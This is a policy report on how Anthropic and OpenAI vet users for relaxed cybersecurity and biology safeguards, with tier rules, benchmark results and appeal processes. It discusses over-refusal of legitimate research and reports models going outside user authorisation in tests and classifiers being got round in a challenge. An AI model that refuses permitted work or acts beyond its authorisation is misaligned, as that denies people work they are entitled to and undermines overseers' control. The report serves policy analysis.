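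They must also attest to security controls against account theft and sharing. For Defense Access, users need a second proof of identity besides a password, and the organisation must replace its API keys (the codes that let its software reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer accepts long-lived keys. Red Team applicants already need phishing-resistant sign-in, along with company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

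Anthropic can enforce some of these rules in its own software. For example, if an organisation in either of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. For requirements such as background checks, Anthropic appears to rely largely on applicants' own statements.

Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this kind of work. A testing firm can show a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without such credentials needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or other evidence of recent work. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic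 doesn't ask to see the contract for every job, so it has to trust that testers have permission to test their targets.

Specialized Access applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government, but does not explain in its help pages what the government looks for or who decides if the two disagree.

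The timetable has changed several times. In July Anthropic aimed to reply within two business days. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set a target of seven business days and said Anthropic would put each applicant in the highest tier that the information supported. By December applicants chose a tier, and Anthropic had introduced the separate targets in the table. It also warned that Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait for a decision on a higher one.

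### Security work for clients

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and bug-hunting its staff do independently. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply again for every service it offers. Each application must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what the clients receive, and name a security contact and the company officer who signs off on it. A firm that uses Claude for clients without this approval can be removed from the programme.

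In October Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services, in which the applicant's staff use Claude and give clients finished work, such as a report or a repaired program. By December it also accepted applications for defensive products whose users could not direct the model or see its raw output. It still did not take applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

Anthropic had given its reason in August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a suggested repair has much less opportunity to do that. Claude Security, the company's own scanning product, uses Mythos to search a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with proposed fixes, without giving the customer access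 to Mythos itself.

### Data retention and who is excused from it

Anthropic requires CVP members to let it store their requests and the model's answers so that it can look for misuse. The default storage period for Mythos models is 30 days. A classifier can stop a dangerous request as it arrives, but Anthropic also wants people to review the alerts its automated systems raise, and they need the stored records to do so.

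This conflicts with zero data retention, which some customers have for confidentiality. In April the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with that arrangement as ineligible and referred them to a sales representative. By July they could open a separate workspace with storage turned on. Since October, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to use the CVP without any storage. The December terms limit this to internal work.

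Customers with both a retention exemption and CVP access are exempt from the main control on that access, although some activity stays blocked for them. Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, does not yet support human review of alerts, so Anthropic offers the CVP there only to customers with a retention exemption. It advises other Bedrock customers to ask their account team about getting one, but its help page gives no criteria.

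Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the customer stores the data in its own cloud and automated monitoring runs on it there. In early December, the company had not yet made this generally available.

### Refusal, mistaken blocks and withdrawal

In October Anthropic published five factors that could lead it to deny access:

- The applicant's main business is not defensive.
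- Anthropic cannot confirm who the applicant is or what it does.
- The applicant operates somewhere with a higher risk that others could divert the capability or force the applicant to hand over access.
- The applicant works mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whom Anthropic treats more cautiously because they might pass on or repurpose the capability.
- The applicant does not meet the requirements of the tier it wants, which rise with the level of access.

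The list gave refused applicants some idea of why they had been refused, though "the legal and regulatory environment" could cover almost any foreign country. By December the list was gone from the help page, but Anthropic may still use the same factors.

The route for complaints also became less clear. In July Anthropic admitted that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered a form for appeals and for reporting wrongly blocked work. The September approval e-mail included an escalation form for false positives, with a promise that staff would review the specific block. The December page has neither form. Approved users with problems get advice on checking their settings, and refused applicants may apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps applicants who forgot a certificate more than those who think Anthropic misjudged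 them.

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic does not mention notice or a hearing. Quick withdrawal makes sense when a criminal may have taken over an account, but a testing firm could lose a tool in the middle of a contract without a clear way to object.

### What approval changes in practice

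Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Anthropic ran each of ten challenges five times. For an ordinary customer, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the classifiers stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

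That last result, 68 per cent, is almost the same as the 67.6 per cent the model achieves with no safeguards. On this test, the safeguards had almost no effect under Red Team Access, so protection depended on whether Anthropic had approved the right people. The four successes with Defense Access also show that the lowest tier allows some offensive work, though the test was small and Anthropic ran it on its own product.

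The early approvals were fast. AppSec Santa's author asked Claude to help analyse a malicious program that targeted AI coding tools, including Claude's own, and Claude refused. The author then applied, citing published research on the program, and Anthropic approved the application in under three and a half hours. After that, Claude answered essentially the same question.

The author concluded from this and other early approvals that acceptance seemed to depend on public, demonstrable work, such as published research, conference talks or a security firm with customers. A few approvals cannot establish this, because nobody knows who was refused. Such a preference would be understandable, since Anthropic can check a public record quickly and a criminal would find one hard to fake. But it would put people whose best work is confidential at a disadvantage. Anthropic's later rules partly address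 this by accepting redacted reports for Red Team Access, though individual researchers cannot apply for that tier.

Anthropic approved Helton within a few days in April, and he thought the verification "wasn't exactly robust". He also reported that, after his approval, Claude did not reliably block a category of work that was supposed to stay barred. This was one user's experience with Opus 4.7 soon after its release, and Anthropic has since changed its models and its tiers. Helton compared the programme to the identity checks banks must make on customers, and wondered whether such checks would protect an AI company in court if they did not work.

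Anthropic's announcements and help pages do not give the number of applications, refusals, narrowed grants or withdrawals of access. Outsiders learn about individual decisions mainly when successful applicants publicise them, since companies that Anthropic turned down or whose access it withdrew have little reason to do so. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered one publicised acceptance in August, and AppSec Santa lists three other companies that had announced theirs in May.

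## OpenAI's Daybreak tiers for cybersecurity work

Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security professionals, has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for penetration testing and other authorised attacks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives more help to customers who pass stricter checks, but its rules also differ from model to model. In November 2026, Blue membership could reduce refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

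### From an identity check to two tiers

The programme began on 5 February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which could work on programming tasks for hours or days, along with automated monitors for suspicious security requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that the monitors might also affect legitimate work. Individuals could verify their identity to avoid some blocks. Teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Nobody in the pilot was allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

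On 14 April OpenAI announced it would expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automated approval, and argued that OpenAI should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic, by contrast, had chosen the recipients of Mythos a week earlier, though OpenAI also gave its new model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, and found the announcement "difficult to follow".

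In May OpenAI gave some defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive tools. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user asked for an attack on a live web address, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only defensive checks, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local server.

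OpenAI released an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, but only to about 30 partner organisations, according to CyberMaterial. On 10 August, OpenAI announced the Blue and Red tiers and another specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for the Red tier.

### What Blue and Red unlock

According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Blue tier removes the classifiers' blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but leaves the model's own refusals in place. This tier suits people who review code, analyse malware or investigate break-ins. The Red tier adds access to models trained to refuse less and do better at specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and combining several exploits into one attack.

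By late November, the effect of each tier depended on the model, as OpenAI set out in its help pages:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
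| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue members get the same safeguards as the public on Astra and on every general model numbered 6.1 or higher, so they have to choose between a newer model that may block their work and an older one that will help. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members, but it has given no date.

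OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to selected Red customers on 5 November. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, as it had Astra, but had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High. The higher rating is the most likely reason that approval for Red does not include GPT-6 Cyber. An organisation that OpenAI trusts with a High model has not necessarily shown that it can protect a Critical one from theft or misuse. OpenAI requires extra security measures for the new model, but it has not published its criteria for choosing the first customers.

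The separate approval may also be temporary. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, relaying a Channel NewsAsia report, said OpenAI planned to extend the model to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all of them on launch day.

OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber more tightly than GPT-5.6-Cyber, though GPT-6 Cyber kept to its limits better in OpenAI's own tests. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without added safety instructions, it went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's results also show that GPT-6 Cyber is better at exploiting specified flaws in a remote target, which makes it more dangerous if misused. It scored 48.5 per cent on a test of this skill, compared with 32.1 per cent for its predecessor,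 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

### The completion test

In August OpenAI published results from an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test's requests included building exploit chains, bypassing a login and turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. Of the two specialised models, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent.

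Blue made so little difference because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses nearly all of these requests, even when no classifier stops them. OpenAI designed the test around advanced requests, so Blue may still be useful for more routine defence. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* instead described the test as covering the requests that defenders usually make, and said that TechRadar could not verify the figures.

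The test measures whether a model will do the work, not how well it does it. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, in which models look for flaws and write reports on them. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

The completion rate also does not measure how well OpenAI vets applicants. A criminal who obtained Red access under a false identity could get the same help as a bank's security team, so a higher completion rate increases the damage a mistaken approval can do.

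In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asked for a program that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Blue, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use the cookies to enter someone's accounts. OpenAI had said in May that its safeguards would continue to block credential theft by trusted users, but for requests like this one, preventing theft now depends heavily on vetting.

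### What applicants supply and what OpenAI weighs

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by e-mail or text. They also need a physical security key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for sign-in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't qualify, because the secret used to sign in must stay on the physical key. Applicants must complete these steps before they can start the identity check.

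An organisation applies by filling in an intake form. OpenAI may ask about its security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the accounts it will use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-verification company Persona then checks the business, and OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks. OpenAI says buying its services does not guarantee approval.

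OpenAI lists four factors it considers: verification of identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor could favour a well-known security company over a small business that wants only to protect itself. It is also hard to reconcile with the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April, because two reviewers could disagree about an applicant's value to the ecosystem much more easily than about whether the applicant has a hardware key. OpenAI doesn't publish the weight it gives each factor or say who makes the final decision.

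OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for smaller defenders, such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. They can register their interest, but they still need approval.

### Why approval leaves reduced refusals off

After approval, an administrator must enable Daybreak for particular users or for a named project on OpenAI's API before an organisation's employees can use it. The default project is not eligible. Users who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a ChatGPT account must then turn on a Daybreak switch before making a request.

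Software that uses the programming interface can specify a tier with each request. With earlier models, requests that didn't specify one got the highest tier available to the software, but since GPT-6.1 Terra they have got standard safeguards. Some older versions of OpenAI's tools have no switch and keep their previous behaviour, so their users don't need to take the extra step.

These steps limit what a single approval covers. OpenAI may approve a company that also runs a public chatbot from the same account. Without separate projects, the chatbot's users might benefit from permission meant for the security team. OpenAI also warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its user's intentions. Keeping the setting off by default exposes fewer tasks to those risks.

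Daybreak is for an organisation's internal security work. Members may not resell access or use it in products for customers. They may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, but OpenAI's definition of internal work excludes security services sold to others. A penetration-testing firm might therefore break the rules by using Daybreak on a client's systems, even with the client's written consent.

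A separate partner programme covers work for customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike could build the models into their products and services.

Red customers must also use single sign-on, which lets an employer manage its staff's access through one login system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through the programming interface only from internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI monitors the model for actions outside the user's authorisation. It also recommends that customers isolate the model from sensitive systems and have people oversee high-risk work. These measures may reveal suspicious behaviour, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, must largely trust that testers have permission.

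OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention examine each interaction separately, although some serious risks become visible only across several. It announces Private Safety Processing, which is intended to address this while preserving zero data retention. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention now generally have to set up Private Safety Processing. Customers approved for Daybreak must still request zero data retention separately.

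### Lost access, a later deadline and unexplained exceptions

In August, some individual Blue members lost their access because of a mistake by OpenAI. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and told these users to reapply by following the instructions in an e-mail. They had to meet the current requirements and had no guarantee of regaining access.

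OpenAI did not disclose how many people lost access or what had gone wrong. If the error was approving people without a proper check, removing their access was reasonable, but if they had passed a proper check, they lost access they had earned. Either way, users had to repeat verification because of OpenAI's error.

At the time, other applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal under OpenAI's August guidance. By late November, OpenAI allowed another attempt if the verification system offered one. But its support staff still could not overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it, so a refused applicant might try again without knowing what to correct.

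In August, OpenAI told individual users that they needed a hardware key by 1 September, but its later help pages gave the deadline as 1 October without explaining the change. The extension gave users another month to buy and register a key, but some accounts could keep reduced refusals during that month without a protection that OpenAI considered necessary.

An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key registered can now lose Daybreak approval. Fixing the settings does not restore access automatically, because the user must also verify her identity again and OpenAI must review the new application. OpenAI can enforce this condition more reliably than most, because it can see an account's security settings but not a contract between a tester and her client.

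OpenAI is less clear about individuals with Red access. According to its help pages, individuals cannot apply for Red, but some "may have access as an exception". These people may have received access earlier, since OpenAI said in its August announcement that both tiers were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI has not confirmed this or said how many individuals have Red access. It also says that its published security requirements for individuals do not cover separately approved Red access, which has its own requirements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what these people had to prove or whether they need a hardware key.

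### Refusals and stolen accounts

Defenders have complained about refusals throughout 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify to remove the safeguards. A block on Astra doesn't stop these attackers, but it may slow a defender who has proved her identity and follows the rules.

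Approved users can also have trouble finding out why a request failed. The cause may be the wrong project, a disabled setting, a model outside their tier, or a safeguard that still applies to everyone. OpenAI's onboarding guide suggests that users test their access by asking for an exploit for the same React flaw it used as an example in May, but warns that a refusal does not prove that access is missing. Users who think a defensive request was wrongly blocked can report it to support.

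The main argument for keeping the limits is that approved accounts are valuable to criminals. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If every Blue account could use Astra with reduced refusals, a criminal would need to take over only one of them to get the same access. His gain would depend on how much better Astra is than the models he can already download. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reported that in OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol under similar conditions. If free models are no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at this work, a stolen account with access to the newest models could be very valuable.

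A hardware key makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password, but it does not stop a dishonest employee or malware on a computer where the user has already signed in. The list of approved internet addresses gives some protection if a criminal copies a company's API key, because the key won't work from the criminal's own network. OpenAI requires that list by default only for GPT-6 Cyber, although GPT-5.6-Cyber also completes nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

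## Exemptions for biological research

Anthropic and OpenAI also block some biology answers and exempt scientists they have vetted. They mainly fear that a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon. Much of the knowledge needed to make one is routine for people who develop vaccines, study poisons or track outbreaks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to pass off dangerous tasks as such research.

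When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, including many it thought were harmless. Otherwise it would have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. When a question is blocked, the conversation switches to Opus 5, a less capable model. On 7 August Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in its tests. Patients, students and clinicians gained the most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable for their work.

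### Anthropic's first exemption

Anthropic has exempted some customers from its biology classifiers since at least May 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that customers with a legitimate business need can use models without the real-time classifiers. Anthropic vets these customers manually, considering whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information.

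An earlier public challenge run by Anthropic suggests how much work an exemption could save an attacker. Participants tried to get past classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded with the first of eight questions, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours. Their answers were usually less detailed than an unrestricted model's. An exempt customer can get full answers immediately, as can anyone who steals its API key. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, particularly those of exempt organisations. It considered abuse of exemptions an unlikely route to a weapon, given its safeguards. Anthropic also cautioned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and might be easier to defeat, so an exemption may save an attacker less work than the challenge suggests.

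### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Biologists can currently seek exemptions from Anthropic through the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which the company developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by 1 September 2026, when it released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. LSVP members get safeguards designed for professional research and development in biology, but the safeguards for other fields stay in place. At first only American organisations had access, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invite-only. By November Anthropic was telling life scientists that they could apply, and had added the newer Mythos 5.2 to the programme.

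The LSVP appears to remove less protection than the 2025 exemption did. Customers with the earlier exemption could use models without the real-time classifiers, whereas LSVP members get more permissive safeguards. The programme also covers some Opus and Sonnet models, which may matter more to a protein designer than access to Mythos. On one of Anthropic's protein-design tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off.

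Confidentiality may be a problem for drug companies, which often want to keep new molecules secret until they have filed a patent. The default 30-day data retention for Mythos models applies to them too. Some cybersecurity customers can keep zero data retention, but Anthropic mentions no similar exception for life scientists.

The less dangerous a model is, the looser the LSVP's safeguards can be. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with expert attacks, automated tests and a tabletop exercise in which biologists with doctorates worked with AI experts. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next level of chemical and biological risk in its policy, so it kept the same safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this finding relies largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final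 version of the model to review for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no comparable outside review for chemical and biological risks. The critique also questions whether Anthropic gave the model enough computing power during testing to show what it could do.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. In August, its *Claude accelerates protein design* presented protein designs made with Mythos and Opus models, while customers still could not use its most capable model for life-science research. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carried a Reuters interview, reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans preclinical drug work in areas that other companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a biotechnology firm that applies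 to the LSVP may be asking a future competitor for permission, and it has to describe its research in the application.

### OpenAI's three routes

OpenAI offers biologists several kinds of access. One, described on the help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. They ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks". OpenAI does not define these risks on the page, so a laboratory working with a dangerous live virus cannot tell in advance how much help it would get.

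Trusted Access for Biology Research seems to be a more developed version of the same idea. It has a public application form and covers OpenAI's mainline (general-purpose) models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation. Their research must fit the institution's mission, and approved customers may do only the work described in their application. The permitted fields include vaccine development, public health, genomics, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means assessing companies for investors.

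The form also covers the applicant's own staff. Applicants attest to channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. They name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion without a refund, and it can change the terms by posting a new version online. The terms do not specify the length of the "access period".

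The third route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for life-science research and released on 16 April 2026. In one test, the best of the model's ten attempts at predicting the function of unpublished RNA sequences beat more than 95 per cent of earlier scores by human experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI first accepted only business customers in the United States, but opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

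Some organisations get access through a partnership. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme pays the access costs of vetted developers working on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, mostly in credits and computing power, along with trusted access to their models, according to a government text republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

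### How biology differs from cybersecurity

A penetration tester can show that a system's owner agreed to a test, but a virologist has no equivalent because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone an escaped pathogen might infect. The closest substitute is authorisation from the virologist's institution, which may also want the project to succeed.

The harm may also be permanent. After a cyberattack, a company can often repair the flaw and restore its systems from backups, but an outbreak can keep spreading long after a developer has closed the account that contributed to it. Medical defences are also slow to develop. OpenAI says a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from the discovery of its target to approval in the United States. Vaccine developers can move much faster in an emergency, but not as fast as a programmer who fixes a flaw the same day. Giving defenders early access, as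 Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, therefore offers less protection in biology than in cybersecurity.

The developer also cannot see what happens in the laboratory, where a scientist can do the dangerous part of the work after reading the model's answer. By contrast, when an AI agent attacks a network, its commands appear in the developer's records if the developer keeps them.

Anthropic expects a would-be weapon maker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives it many chances to detect the attempt through monitoring. But an honest researcher may also ask dozens of questions over months, so persistence alone is weak evidence of bad intent. A project lasting months also outlasts the 30-day storage period for Mythos, so reviewers may never see its early and late stages together unless something raises an alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection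 is weaker against someone who needs only a little help from the model.

These limits help explain why OpenAI's biology form includes so many questions about insider threats. Only colleagues are likely to notice when an approved scientist starts working on something else.

### Biosafety committees and specialised tools

Many American research institutions already have an institutional biosafety committee that could help with these checks. These committees review plans for hazardous biological work and the safety precautions. In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, proposed giving them a stronger role. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace guidelines that focus on genetically engineered material with a policy covering all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

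The proposal concerns laboratory safety, but AI developers could use the committees too. An applicant could submit its committee's approval, and the developer could compare the approved experiments with the help the applicant wants. The committee could also tell the developer when a project ends or changes. The developer would then have a local contact who understands the work and can visit the laboratory.

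However, a committee works for the institution that wants access, much as the reviewers at Microsoft and OpenAI work for the company that wants the sale. Its members may know how to contain a virus but not what a model could add to the project. They may never review purely computational work, and a start-up without federal funding may not have a committee.

Access checks may be even more important for biological AI tools, which are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that refusal training and automated misuse detection are common safeguards for language models but only theoretical ones for biological tools. One difficulty is defining a dangerous output, because a language model may describe a harmful step in plain words, whereas a biological tool may return a sequence whose effects nobody knows until someone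 tests it. Controls on who can use a tool are already widespread for both kinds of model and have precedents in human genomics.

Such controls work only while someone can restrict access to the tool. Developers cannot withdraw copies of open-source tools that people have already downloaded, such as Evo 2, which analyses DNA, and ProGen2, which generates proteins. A managed-access scheme would therefore be most useful for tools that developers have not yet released. It could leave low-risk tools open and vet only the users of tools with dangerous abilities, such as redesigning parts of a virus.

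Another option is to control the training data. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on the use of sensitive biological data in AI training. Such limits would mean vetting the relatively few people who build these models instead of everyone who uses them. They would also need their own exemption process, since vaccine researchers may have good reasons to train a model on data about dangerous viruses.

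### Evidence of wrongly blocked research

Both companies admit that their safeguards hinder legitimate work. OpenAI says they can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers criticised Fable 5 at its launch for sending biology and chemistry questions to an older model.

It is much harder to say how much research the blocks have delayed. Anthropic's 85 per cent figure mostly reflects everyday medical and educational questions. When a virologist's legitimate question goes to Opus, Anthropic does not count it as a false positive, because it means to block dual-use research whoever asks. The classifier could therefore make almost no errors by Anthropic's standards and still block the questions she needs answered.

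SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older ones from the same family because they refuse risky tasks. On a broader test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The average loss across science may be small, but it is a poor guide to the effect on laboratories that work on pathogens or toxins, where the blocks are concentrated.

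Switching between models can also make a study less reliable. If Fable answers some questions and Opus answers others, differences in the results may come from the models rather than the biology. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model and every switch, and to repeat important analyses.

### Who can pass the vetting

One objection to these programmes is that they favour large institutions in rich countries. A small public health laboratory may lack the lawyers, security department and OpenAI account representative that a pharmaceutical company has, even if it is the first to see a new disease. OpenAI's biology terms also require most customers to cover third-party claims that arise from a breach, which could deter a university with a small budget. The early customers for GPT-Rosalind included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher, and both GPT-Rosalind and Mythos 5.1 went first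 to American organisations.

The companies can reply that they started with a small group and then expanded. GPT-Rosalind is now available worldwide, and OpenAI pays for access in its biodefence programme. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world. But cheaper access to Claude does not help a toxicologist whose questions still go to a weaker model.

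A better defence of the security requirements is that a thief who wants an exempt account will look for the laboratory with the weakest security, however good its science. This justifies holding every applicant to the same security standard, but not preferring those with a famous name or an existing contract. Developers could help smaller laboratories meet the standard. They could also let them work through a larger institution that already meets it, though the smaller laboratories would then depend on that institution's goodwill.

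## Military exceptions and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government agencies can get exemptions from Anthropic too, but they negotiate them in contracts instead of joining a verification programme. A laboratory that dislikes Anthropic's conditions can accept them or use another model, but the Pentagon had more power. When Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use, the government banned its products, and the Pentagon then created its own process for exemptions from the ban.

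### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

In June 2024, Anthropic made two of its Claude 3 models available to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. It also announced contractual exceptions to its Usage Policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

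Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March 2026 and still online in early June, shows that the rules had changed little by that date. It still gives intelligence analysis as the only example. The page adds domestic surveillance to the list of uses that remain forbidden, but the general policy had prohibited it since June 2024, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026).

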